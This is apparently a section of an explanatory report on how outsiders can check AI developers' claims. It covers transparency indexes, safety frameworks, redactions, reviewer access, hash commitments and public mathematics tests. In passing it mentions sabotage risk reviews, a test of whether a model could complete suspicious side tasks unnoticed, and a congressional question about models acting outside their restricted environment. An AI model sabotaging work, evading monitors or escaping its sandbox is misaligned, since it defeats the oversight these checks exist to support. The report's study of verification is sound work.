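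The 2024 average was 58, and Wan and colleagues treat the fall as a loss of transparency. The two averages are hard to compare because only 9 of the 100 indicators stayed the same, several became stricter, and the companies were not all the same. The size of the decline is therefore uncertain, but some of it is certainly real. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training energy and computation in 2024 but not in 2025.

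A company can also earn the point for an indicator by disclosing less than the indicator's name suggests. For example, it can earn the point for energy use by stating that it doesn't have the figure and naming the supplier that does. This is reasonable, since it tells people whom to ask, but they still don't know how much energy the company used.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) has a wider scope and relies more on judgement. The institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, gathered evidence on nine companies from public documents and a survey, with a cutoff date of 3 June 2026. Seven experts then graded each company in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms and information sharing. The evidence covers 37 indicators, but each expert decided how much weight to give them.

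| Company | Overall grade | Score (A = 4.0) | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | B- |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D- |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | D- |

The Future of Life Institute publishes only the averages of the experts' grades and keeps the individual grades confidential. Readers therefore can't tell whether the seven experts broadly agreed that Anthropic deserved a C+, or whether some gave it a B and others a D. xAI failed with 0.65, and 0.7 would have been a D-, so a slightly higher grade from one or two experts could have changed the result. Judged against the table of errors at the start of this section, the index would do poorly on at least uncertainty and the scoring rule.

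A safety framework is a company's policy for identifying and managing catastrophic risks from its models. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria that they had adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, OpenAI scored 33%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that combined the best existing practice on every criterion would score only 54%.

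The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard, since aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop theirs. But some of the weaknesses are basic. All 12 companies scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would accept, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them, which is the same problem as Anthropic's "very low". The companies also tended to write that they "may consider" important steps such as pausing development, which makes it hard to tell afterwards whether they kept their word.

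Stelling and colleagues published their reasons and supporting quotations for all 780 scores, so readers can dispute any of them. They also disclosed that SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, the company that came third with 24%. Readers therefore know to examine G42's scores first, though the connection doesn't show that they are wrong. The results are somewhat out of date because the researchers assessed a May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, which the company replaced in February 2026.

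Meta scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind in this study, 21% to 20%, but the Future of Life Institute put Google DeepMind well ahead. Both results can be right, because Meta's framework contained more explicit commitments, while the institute also considered research, testing and conduct. Neither ranking alone shows which company is safer.

### Complete and wrong

A document can satisfy every item on a checklist and still be wrong. McCaslin and colleagues say that STREAM rates the reporting of a test, not the quality of the test or of its conclusions. Stelling and colleagues give a similar caution about their own scores, because a company could define its danger thresholds clearly but set them too high to catch a dangerous model before release. A company may also break the commitments that earned it a good score. xAI's framework committed it to sharing test results, but xAI released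 Grok 4 without a system card.

Vishwarupe and colleagues wrote a sample entry to show how their list of claims would work. The entry is about training a model to refuse dangerous requests, and it includes the test, the size of the effect, a confidence interval and whether the evidence is public. But they wrote that the training "reduces" the refusal rate "from 71% to 94%", which is an increase. Someone checking only that the required items were present would approve this entry. Readers can catch the mistake only because the entry includes both percentages.

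A complete record makes errors easier to find, but someone still has to look for them. The scores also reward effort in writing. In the transparency index, companies that prepared their own reports and engaged more with the researchers scored considerably higher, and a company can do both without testing its models any better. A low score also doesn't show that a company's claims are false. METR, for example, faulted Anthropic's evidence on automated R&D but agreed with its conclusion.

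### What the law requires

Laws in California and the European Union cover AI developers' safety frameworks. California's SB 53 requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a framework that explains how they manage risk, including the risk from models that only their own staff use. The threshold for such models is 10^26 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) in training. New York's law on advanced AI, the RAISE Act, takes effect in January 2027.

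The EU's AI Act sets a lower threshold, 10^25 operations, for treating general-purpose models as a systemic risk. Developers of these models must evaluate them using standardised protocols that reflect the state of the art. They can show that they comply by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework. A framework sent only to the AI Office lets a regulator check the developer but adds nothing to the public record. Companies that had signed the code scored slightly higher than others on the transparency index. Wan and colleagues attribute most of the difference to disclosures on matters such as usage policies, which do little to help anyone check a test result.

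A framework sets out how a developer intends to test its models and respond to danger. It does not contain the runs, prompts and transcripts that outsiders would need to check a particular result. A developer can therefore comply fully with a duty to publish a framework and still leave outsiders unable to check for most of the errors in the table.

SB 53 provides for fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. The fines also give developers a reason to promise less. A company that says only that it "may consider" a pause "as appropriate" has almost nothing to violate, whereas an outsider could prove that it broke a commitment to pause development when a model passes a stated score.

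## Reviewing evidence that cannot be published

Some of the records that outsiders need would be dangerous to publish. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (7 April 2026), Carlini, Cheng and colleagues at Anthropic reported that the company's model had found thousands of serious security vulnerabilities in widely used software. Over 99% of these were still unfixed, so publishing the evidence would have helped attackers break in. The researchers acknowledged that this made some of their claims difficult to verify.

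### Reasons and pretexts

Developers withhold evidence for several reasons, which protect different people.

| Reason | Whom publication would harm | What the developer can usually still publish |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | People whom an attacker could hurt by using the details | Scores, the number of tasks and the test procedure |
| Security | The developer and its users, if the details help someone steal a model or get round its safeguards | How often a safeguard failed |
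| Trade secrets | The developer, which would lose an advantage over competitors | A range or a ratio instead of the exact figure |
| Privacy | Users and staff whose words are in the record | Counts, or transcripts without identifying details |
| Keeping a test usable | Future testers, because later models may train on the published answers | A sample question, and questions no longer in use |
| Embarrassment | The developer's reputation | All of it |

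Developers are unlikely to admit that they are withholding evidence because it is embarrassing, so outsiders have to infer this from how well the stated reason fits what the developer withholds. A good reason usually covers only part of a document. The danger of publishing an attack method, for example, does not explain why a developer would withhold the number of attacks that succeeded. Many good reasons also stop applying over time. The details of a vulnerability are much less dangerous once users have installed the fix. And few good reasons justify refusing to show the material to a reviewer who has promised secrecy and can protect it. If a developer withholds a whole document from everyone indefinitely, the stated reason probably isn't the full explanation.

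In August 2026, Greg Casar, a member of the US Congress, asked Anthropic for the logs of three cybersecurity incidents involving its models. Anthropic did not provide the logs in its reply, but said that the safeguards on its released products would have prevented the models' behaviour. Casar (2026) answered that nobody outside the company could evaluate this assurance without the logs.

The logs may well contain details that would help an attacker or identify a victim, which would justify withholding parts of them. But according to Casar, Anthropic also failed to say how many times in the past year one of its internally deployed models had acted outside its restricted environment. A count would be of little use to an attacker, so the reasons for withholding the logs do not explain why it was missing. The omission doesn't show that Anthropic was hiding something embarrassing, because it may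 not have had a reliable count, and it had agreed to an independent review by METR.

### Marked redactions

The simplest remedy is for the developer to publish the document with the secret passages removed, mark each gap and give a reason for it. Anthropic did this in its report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, meaning actions that the model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which METR wrote after reading the unredacted text, assessed the redactions on four criteria:

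- Scope: how much Anthropic removed, and what kind of material it was.
- Justification: whether METR agreed with the reasons that Anthropic gave publicly.
- Balance: whether the redactions struck a reasonable balance between Anthropic's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency.
- Materiality: whether any redaction mattered to METR's disagreements with the report.

Anthropic made five redactions, labeling four as protecting intellectual property and one as protecting public safety. METR accepted the first label, although one of the four passages contained no intellectual property and was only commercially sensitive. It would have changed the second label to "public safety and operational security". METR thought that publishing any of the five passages would have had some downside for Anthropic without significantly improving the public's understanding of the risk. It added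 that Anthropic could have published some of the information in one passage with little downside.

METR's correction to the public safety label is useful because readers have only the label to explain the redaction. They might reasonably assume that a redaction for public safety protects everyone, but METR told them that this one also protected the company's own operations.

The materiality criterion concerns only whether a redaction mattered to METR's disagreements with Anthropic, so redacting a passage that persuaded METR to agree could still satisfy the criterion. METR partly addressed this gap by also stating that the redacted information had no large influence on its conclusions.

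Readers also can't tell from redaction marks what was never in the document. Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions from METR, and some of the answers changed METR's assessment but did not appear in Anthropic's report. For example, Anthropic disclosed that an automated scan for bad incentives had failed on 4% of its training environments. It also told METR that a test of whether the model could complete suspicious side tasks unnoticed had methodological problems, and that the model was probably worse at this than the published score suggested. This made METR slightly less worried about the model's performance on the test, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected problems in Anthropic's other experiments. Readers know about these answers only because METR mentioned them in its review. As in its review on automated R&D, METR did not assess whether Anthropic should have included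 them in its report.

### What disclosure laws allow

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lets developers redact the documents it requires them to publish. A redaction must be necessary to protect trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe the character of the redaction and the justification for it, and must keep the unredacted information for five years. New York's RAISE Act has a similar clause and also requires developers to keep the unredacted information for five years, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

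Under either clause, a developer could argue that even describing a redacted passage would reveal too much. California requires a description only as far as the reasons for secrecy permit, and New York only where possible (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). California's clause also doesn't require an independent reader to confirm that a redaction was necessary. But the developer must keep the original, so an investigator could at least compare it with the public version later.

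A developer may not need to redact much, because SB 53 requires large developers to publish only summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, and a summary can leave things out without marking the gaps. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about such risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. The public cannot obtain these summaries through the state's public records law.

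### Controlled access and the reviewer's statement

METR first applied its four criteria in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. METR conducted the review under controlled access.

1. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report and the version it planned to publish. It also shared a draft of its own internal review, sample data from its tests of the models' alignment and evidence it had used to decide that Opus 4 had not crossed a capability threshold.
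2. METR sent Anthropic a checklist of the assumptions on which it expected its assessment to depend. It followed up on the answers in writing and in interviews with staff, and asked whether any employee had raised concerns about the report as a whistleblower.
3. METR compared the two versions of the report, confirmed that Anthropic had marked the redactions where they occurred, and recommended that Anthropic summarise some of the missing information.
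4. METR published its conclusions, tried to indicate which of them relied on secret evidence, and stated which redactions were material.

Anthropic redacted two pieces of information from the report that METR reviewed. The first was an estimate of how much more effective compute it had used to train Opus 4 than an earlier model. Effective compute is the computation that would have been needed to reach the same performance with a fixed set of algorithms. The second was details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. METR thought both redactions were appropriate, but it disclosed that it had relied on the secret information when it agreed that the report's conclusions also applied to Opus 4.1. Readers therefore know that they have to take this part of the review on trust.

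A summary of redactions is most useful when it shows which conclusions each redaction affects. For Model X, a reviewer might write, "We read all 59 transcripts. The developer withheld nine pages on attack methods and three on training. Our conclusion that no attempt succeeded depends on the nine pages but not on the three." Readers would learn much less from a statement that the redactions were reasonable, because a developer can have a good reason to withhold evidence that a conclusion depends on.

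Readers still have to trust that the reviewer understood the material and reported it honestly. The reviewer has to trust that the developer supplied a genuine and complete record. METR could not publish Anthropic's answers to the checklist, so nobody else can check them for mistakes.

Controlled access also creates a security risk, because reviewers who hold secrets become targets for attackers. An August notice in METR's *Updates* (2026) describes two security incidents from earlier that year. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's systems. METR believes they did not reach any sensitive information.

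### Committing now and publishing later

If evidence only has to stay secret for a while, a developer can publish a hash of a document now and the document itself later. A hash function turns a document of any length into a short string of characters. The same document always produces the same string, but changing one letter produces a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody can feasibly work back from the string to the document or find two documents that produce the same string.

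Suppose the developer of Model X has finished its 59 attempts and an outside tester is about to run ten more. The developer doesn't want to influence the tester by announcing its result, but the tester wants to be sure the developer won't change that result afterwards.

1. The developer writes "Model X completed 1 of 59 attempts" and adds a long random number.
2. It hashes the whole text and publishes the hash somewhere that it can't edit, such as a public mailing list.
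3. The tester runs the ten attempts and publishes the outcome.
4. The developer publishes its text, including the random number. Anyone can hash the text and compare the result with the hash from step 2. If the developer had changed the 1 to a 0, the two would not match.

Without the random number, the tester could discover the result early. Only 60 results are possible, from 0 to 59 completions, so the tester could hash all 60 sentences in under a second and see which one matched. A random number of 128 bits has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values. Trying them all for one sentence would take about 10^19 years at a trillion guesses a second.

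The hash proves that the developer had this text when it published the hash, but not that the text is true. The developer could also have published 60 hashes, one for every possible result, and later opened only the one it liked. Readers therefore need to know how many hashes a developer has published and what happened to the rest.

Anthropic used this method in April 2026, when Carlini and colleagues published 15 hashes of reports and attack programs covering web browsers, a smartphone lock screen, cryptography libraries and other software. They noted that the hashes proved nothing about the contents of the files, which could even be empty. They promised to replace each hash with a link to the document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the affected party.

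A copy of the post from 17 July still showed all 15 as hashes. Anthropic had not necessarily missed a deadline, because the period for a flaw reported on 7 April would have run until 20 August. Anthropic has since started a much larger public ledger of hashes, but outsiders cannot look up the original 15 there, because the ledger's longer type of hash and different document format would give the same finding a different hash.

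The ledger went online in May. On 2 November, Anthropic (2026) listed 7,349 entries and said it had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to software maintainers and knew of 629 that had been fixed. It did not say how many entries it had opened. The best outside count is in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), written for VulnCheck, a company that sells information about vulnerabilities. In early September, Garrity found 202 fixed findings from 113 projects among the ledger's 2,736 entries. Anthropic names the project only when it opens an entry, so it had presumably opened at least those 202, or about 7% of the ledger at the time.

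Opened entries let outsiders check claims they previously had to accept. In April, Carlini and colleagues reported that expert contractors agreed exactly with Claude's severity rating for 89% of 198 vulnerabilities. Garrity compared Claude's ratings with the maintainers' where the ledger had both. Claude rated 91.5% of these findings high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. Maintainers apply their own projects' rules, which may explain part of the difference. Anthropic can't lower Claude's original ratings without detection, because they are in the documents it hashed.

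The ledger has also shown several limits of hash commitments:

- A hash doesn't force anyone to open it. In June, Garrity (2026), in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, found ten undisclosed findings that had already passed Anthropic's 90-day window, although the policy allows extensions.
- A date supplied by the developer proves little. Anthropic warns that the commitment date in the ledger comes from its own records and can be earlier than the date on which it computed the hash. An independent copy is better evidence. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, posted the dashboard's count of 1,596 disclosed vulnerabilities to a security mailing list on 23 May. That fixes the count but not the individual hashes. Anthropic publishes a hash of its whole dataset with each update, and anyone who saved one could use it to detect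 later changes to that version.
- Some entries will never open. Garrity counted 245 withdrawn entries in September, more than the number of fixed ones. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), a withdrawal can mean that the finding was wrong or already known, or that an edit gave it a new hash. If Anthropic withdraws an entry before opening it, readers see only the hash and the date, so they can't tell which of these happened. But Anthropic's rules forbid removing any hash, so readers can at least count the withdrawals.

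Anthropic's description of the hashed documents doesn't mention a random number. This probably doesn't matter for most findings, because each document contains a long technical description and usually a hash of the attack program, so an outsider could hardly guess its contents. The same format would be unsafe for a short document such as a test score, because an outsider could guess the score and check the guess against the hash.

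### Proofs and secure hardware

A hash can't show that the developer ran the test described in the document. Cryptographic proofs and secure hardware can provide some evidence that it did, without revealing the model.

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove that they carried out a calculation correctly without revealing all the numbers in it. The developer first publishes a hash of the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The tester then supplies the tasks, and the developer runs the model and returns its answers with a proof that a model with that hash produced them. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights, so they don't have to trust the developer's word about which model ran.

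The main obstacle is cost. Large models do billions of arithmetic operations for each token, and proving that this arithmetic was done correctly takes far more computation than doing it. The test of Model X allows up to 5.9 billion tokens, or 59 attempts of 100 million each. If, for illustration, a proof cost 1,000 times as much as the run, a test that cost $50,000 to run would cost $50 million to prove. Even a much smaller multiple would make it expensive to prove every step of a long test.

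The developer could save money by committing to all the outputs and then proving only a random sample. As with clean test runs, a sample of 300 steps has about a 95% chance of exposing a developer that fakes 1% of them. Sampling is much less likely to catch a developer that only has to fake one step, such as the last one in a successful attack.

Secure hardware requires much less computation. A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a computer chip designed to stop even the machine's owner from reading or changing what runs inside it. The developer loads the model and the test program into it. The chip hashes both, runs the test and signs a statement containing the hashes and the result. Anyone can check the signature using the manufacturer's public key. The slowdown can be modest, but readers have to trust the manufacturer and the chip's defences, which researchers have repeatedly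 found ways to break in chips of this kind. This is a serious concern when the developer keeps the chip in its own building and has a strong reason to tamper with it.

Both methods show only that a particular model gave particular answers. They don't show that the test was good, that the harness brought out the model's best performance or that the model was trying. In the test of Model X, they would also have to cover the simulated network, because a developer could otherwise run the genuine model against a network that was impossible to attack. Unless the developer provides similar evidence for its public service, customers can't tell whether they are using the model that it tested.

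### Does a trusted reader only move the trust?

Under controlled access, the public still can't check the evidence and has to trust METR instead of Anthropic, which may limit how much the access achieves. But METR gains less than Anthropic does from a favourable verdict, and it would damage its own reputation by approving a false claim. Its published disagreements with Anthropic are some evidence that it does not simply approve what it reads. However, METR needs AI companies to keep giving it access, so it has a reason to avoid offending them.

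Several readers with different interests can review the evidence, such as an evaluator, a government institute and an expert chosen by the developer's critics. If each of these three has a 30% chance of missing or not reporting a serious problem, and their failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.3^3, or 2.7%. Readers who rely on the same company for access or money are more likely to fail together, so adding more of them helps less.

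Adding readers doesn't help if the developer withholds the document that reveals the problem. If there is a 20% chance of that, and a 2.7% chance that every reader misses the problem when the document is shared, the chance that the problem stays hidden is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.027, or about 22%. Most of that risk comes from the developer's choice of what to share. Reducing it requires a source of evidence that the developer doesn't control, such as a whistleblower or a court order.

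The readers must also be free to disagree in public. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives selected organisations access to Mythos Preview so that they can find and fix vulnerabilities. Quartz (2026) reported in May that Anthropic was changing the terms to let these partners share their findings outside the programme, with regulators, industry bodies and the public. Outsiders can learn more from several readers if they can compare the readers' findings.

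Each additional reader makes a leak more likely. If each has a 2% chance of leaking the material, the chance of at least one leak is about 6% with three readers and 18% with ten. That risk may be acceptable for a trade secret, since the developer bears most of the loss. For instructions that could help someone make a biological weapon, even 6% is probably too high, so the developer may have to settle for one or two readers.

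## Testing a claimed capability in public

Outsiders can test some claimed capabilities without the developer's records. If a company claims that its model can prove new theorems, outsiders can give the model some theorems and check the proofs. How much they learn depends largely on who chose the theorems and whether that person already knew how the model would do.

### Demonstrations and experiments

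In 1984 Britain's Central Electricity Generating Board, which moved spent nuclear fuel by rail, crashed a diesel train at 100 miles per hour into one of the flasks used to carry the fuel, and the flask survived. The board's chairman, Walter Marshall, said on camera that people who still weren't convinced never would be. Later that year, American government agencies crashed an airliner by remote control in the Californian desert to test a fuel additive. The additive was meant to stop the fuel from spreading as a fine mist, which catches fire easily, but the plane burst into flames.

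The sociologist Harry Collins compared the two crashes in *Public Experiments and Displays of Virtuosity* (1988), distinguishing an experiment, whose result nobody knows beforehand, from a demonstration, which someone who already knows the result arranges for others to see. The train crash was a demonstration, because the board had run years of tests on models and was confident the flask would hold. A demonstration can be honest, but this one showed only that the flask could survive the accident the board had chosen, and Greenpeace argued that other accidents would be worse.

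The Americans had also planned a demonstration, but it became more like an experiment. The plane came down at the wrong angle, and a steel cutter meant to tear open a wing sliced into an engine. Viewers saw a fireball and concluded that the fuel had failed. Specialists could reasonably disagree, since the crash was harsher than planned and ordinary fuel might have burned worse. Experts had less to learn from the other demonstration, although it was more convincing.

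AI developers mostly publish demonstrations. On 1 August 2026 OpenAI released *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a selection of results that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had produced on long-standing open problems. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI claimed to have spent less than $2,000 on each result but did not say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. OpenAI chose the ten after seeing the results, so readers can't tell whether Astra solves half of the problems it tries or one in 200.

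### Fixing the test beforehand

The essay *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) makes a deliberately loose prediction that some AI tools will soon do some research-level mathematics, at some expense, with some human supervision and some rate of success. Almost anyone could agree with that, but people disagree about the specifics that should replace each "some". Anyone running a public test has to set those specifics before the results are seen.

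1. The organisers choose the tasks and publish how they chose them, so that nobody can drop the ones that went badly.
2. They seal the answers. They can encrypt them or publish a hash, so that participants can't look them up and the organisers can't change them.
3. They fix the harness, the budget, the human help allowed and the deadline.
4. They collect every output, with complete logs, before they release the answers.
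5. People who know the subject grade the outputs without knowing which system produced which.
6. The organisers publish the outputs and the grades, including the cases on which the graders disagreed.

A test that skips some of these steps can still be informative, but the omissions usually lead to arguments about what the result means.

### First Proof

In February 2026 eleven mathematicians ran a test of this kind called First Proof. One of them, Daniel Spielman, told Scientific American that almost all papers about people using language models came from the companies that make the models, which made the papers read like "a bit of an advertisement".

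On 5 February, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) published ten questions from their own research in *First Proof*. They explain that each question had arisen naturally in someone's work, and that its author had a proof of roughly five pages or less, which had never appeared online or in a talk. They posted the proofs in encrypted form and promised to release them on 13 February. Most of the questions were lemmas, minor theorems that lead up to a larger result.

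The organisers had tried about 20 candidate questions on public models from Google and OpenAI. They opted out of having their conversations used for training, but Google would still keep the text for three days and OpenAI for 30. This slightly weakened the test's secrecy, and two larger problems appeared once the answers were out. Howlett (2026), in *First Proof is AI’s toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, reports that a proof nearly identical to the ninth proof already existed, and that an archived copy of one author's website contained a sketch of the first proof. The models still failed to fill the gaps in the sketch.

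Abouzaid and colleagues fixed the ten questions, their answers and the deadline in advance, but did not specify a grading scheme or run the participants' systems. They wrote that the questions were not yet a benchmark. The number of proofs counted as correct then changed as experts read them.

On 14 February OpenAI's chief scientist wrote that six of the company's ten proofs had a high chance of being correct, and Howlett reported that mathematicians had already pointed to possible holes in at least one. Six days later, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) listed five such proofs, for problems 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10. The company now believed its proof of problem 2 was wrong, based on the organisers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis. Google DeepMind's agent, Aletheia, appeared to have solved six problems, according to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians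 struggle to foretell their own future*, although experts disagreed about one of them.

| Systems | Problems apparently solved |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal model | 5, after a first claim of 6 |
| Google DeepMind's Aletheia | 6, one of them disputed |
| Either of the two companies | Up to 8, some perhaps only partly |
| Public models in the organisers' own tests | 2 |
| Public models, including everything outsiders built on them | 3 |

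Outside participants also made claims. In *Takeaways from the First-Proof Trenches*, Armstrong, Kempe and Munos reported that they had "AI-solved" problems 3 and 10, but marked both as still under audit, which is sensible when nobody else has read a proof.

The companies' counts also don't show how much of the work people did. OpenAI wrote that its staff sometimes suggested that the model retry a promising strategy, asked it to expand parts of a proof after feedback from experts, and for some problems picked the best of several attempts. In *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI*, the blogger siliconreckoner points out that First Proof's rules barred human mathematical input. The organisers later wrote that they had not enforced any rules in this round, and OpenAI conceded that its process was not a properly controlled evaluation. Its five proofs are therefore good evidence of what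 the model could do with help from OpenAI's researchers, but weaker evidence of what it could do alone. Google claimed that nobody had intervened in Aletheia's work, but outsiders could not confirm this.

Grading was also harder than the organisers expected. Aletheia produced two attempts at problem 7, one valid and one invalid. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) describes the fatal error in the invalid attempt as highly concealed. To test whether an AI checker could find it, the researchers first had to shorten the text and add an assumption that experts in this area take for granted. Otherwise the checker was likely to flag the missing assumption and overlook the real error. Graders therefore need to know which assumptions a field leaves unstated, as well as how to follow an argument.

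### The second round

*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers ran the next test themselves. Between 28 May and 1 June, they gave ten new problems to four systems, each on a fresh cloud machine, with 24 hours and no further interaction. Every system had to use models that anyone could buy access to, and the organisers had to be free to publish all the code, logs and outputs.

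Thirty mathematicians then refereed 39 proofs, with at least two referees for each. They saw only code names such as Ocelot and Badger. A proof passed if the editors judged it to be essentially flawless or to need only minor revisions. Nature reported that no earlier test had combined research-level questions, problems absent from the training data and formal grading by mathematicians.

| System | Main model | Problems passed | Cost of the run |
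|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 6 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot Harness (UCLA) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro with a single prompt | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | About $1,014 |

Together the four systems solved seven of the ten problems. On one problem in geometry, none made substantial progress. On another, about equations with random noise, ProofCouncil found a correct proof by a route the human authors had not taken. With only ten problems, the difference between solving five and solving six could easily be due to chance.

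Even a difference that small depends on which problems are counted. *ProofCouncil* (2026) reports that its system solved six of nine problems and the single prompt solved four. This leaves out problem 6, which the single prompt solved but the system could not answer because of errors at OpenAI's end. On all ten problems, the result is six to five. The nine-problem comparison is fairer to ProofCouncil's method, while the ten-problem one describes what happened. Readers can choose between them because the organisers published the verdict for every proof.

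The organisers told referees to rate any correct and comprehensible proof at least "minor revisions", however bad its citations, so a pass doesn't mean the citations are sound. Three systems passed problem 2 by adapting a published proof by Richard Schwartz, who had set the problem, and two of them didn't cite his paper at all. Abouzaid and colleagues write that such a solution from a human would have led to a charge of plagiarism. On problem 4, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro credited the problem's author with a theorem he had never stated, which was essentially the one it had to prove. All three referees noticed, but someone who didn't look up the citation might not have.

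The organisers had tested several public models on the candidate problems in April, and none of those models solved any of the final ten. The ten are therefore not a random sample of mathematical research, and the results concern problems that were slightly too hard for those models to solve in a quick attempt.

The stricter terms also prevented the second round from checking the companies' best claims from the first. OpenAI was the only company to enter. Harvard FAS reported that the organisers turned down offers to test internal models because they wanted to inform the public about systems it could use. That choice was reasonable, but it left the gap between eight problems and three in February largely unexplained.

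Most tests also can't recruit thirty expert referees for ten problems. AI checkers are a possible substitute. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) reports a trial of them on 94 attempts at First Proof problems, 59 of them invalid. The checkers were allowed to reject at most 5% of the valid proofs. Under that limit, asking a model for a verdict caught none of the invalid proofs, a vote among 16 answers caught 36%, and OSVerify, which uses one agent to propose errors and another to decide whether they are real, caught 58%. Liu is one of OSVerify's developers. The trial deliberately used a weak model, so a stronger one would probably do better. But a checker that misses about four in ten invalid proofs can only help referees find errors, and can't certify that a proof has none.

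### Open and sealed tasks

First Proof's questions can be used only once, because later models can train on the published answers. Writing new ones is slow. Abouzaid and colleagues estimate that a typical mathematician creates and solves only a few suitable questions a year. Most benchmarks therefore reuse their tasks, and their makers have to decide whether to publish those tasks.

SWE-bench Verified, the collection of software tasks that Anthropic used for Opus 4.6, is open. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of it, which The Decoder covered in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. OpenAI found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. It also examined 138 of the 500 problems, which models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of those 138 had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also audited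 SWE-bench Pro, another open collection.

At least 82 of the 500 problems, or about 16%, are therefore faulty. A model that always wrote correct code might score only around 84%, unless its code happened to pass the faulty tests. A model that had seen the original solutions in training could score higher. The two defects push the score in opposite directions, so nobody can tell from the score alone how good the model is. Faulty tests also affect claims that a model is weak. Opus 4.6 solved fewer than half of Anthropic's 45 hard problems, but if those resemble the ones that OpenAI audited, faulty tests may have caused some of the failures.

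SWE-bench Verified is open, so OpenAI could find these errors in a benchmark it had not built alone, and anyone else can check the audit. A private benchmark avoids most of the leakage but prevents much of this checking. FrontierMath, a set of several hundred difficult mathematics problems, is private apart from 12 examples. Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs it, published a corrected version, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, in June 2026 after finding errors that affected 42% of all the problems. Outsiders had been quoting scores on the earlier version for well over a year, and very few of them could have found the errors.

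Someone also has to keep the test problems and their solutions secret. Abouzaid and colleagues note that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to some of its problems and solutions. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected set of the hardest problems. Access to the answers doesn't mean that OpenAI trained on them, and the best evidence that it didn't would be similar performance on new problems that OpenAI has never held. But a competitor without such access has a fair complaint, and readers can't judge that complaint from the score.

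As a compromise, First Proof keeps the answers sealed until the test and then publishes everything. Outsiders can then look for mistakes, but each new test needs new questions. A test can also use unsolved problems, which have no answers to leak. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) presents a public collection of mathematical statements in a form that a computer can check. Where a proof already existed, the researchers hid it from the models during the test, though a model could still have learned the proof in training.

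### One model, two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can work out the rules of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. On 3 September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published two scores for the same model in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra scored 62.7% in the foundation's Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models. It scored 99.9% in the foundation's Provider Adapter harness, which uses features OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in memory.

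OpenAI wrote that Astra "saturates" the test. The Next Web headlined its report *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system about as capable as people in every area. The foundation said it was not claiming that Astra had reached that level.

Both of Astra's scores are genuine, but they support different claims. The lower score is the right one for comparing models. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in July, and comparing that with Astra's 99.9% would credit Astra itself with whatever OpenAI's memory features contributed. The 99.9% score is appropriate for claims about what Astra can do with good tools, and it is the safer figure for judging danger because an attacker would use the best harness available.

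The headline therefore separates the model from the harness too sharply, because solving the test's puzzles requires both a model and some kind of harness. A developer that has scores from both kinds of harness should publish both.

### Claimed discoveries

Some discoveries are easy to check. A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their positions. For decades nobody knew whether one existed with 668 rows. Liu reports that three researchers working with Claude announced one in August 2026. A reader can test it without knowing how they found it, by using a computer to compare all 222,778 pairs of rows, which takes moments.

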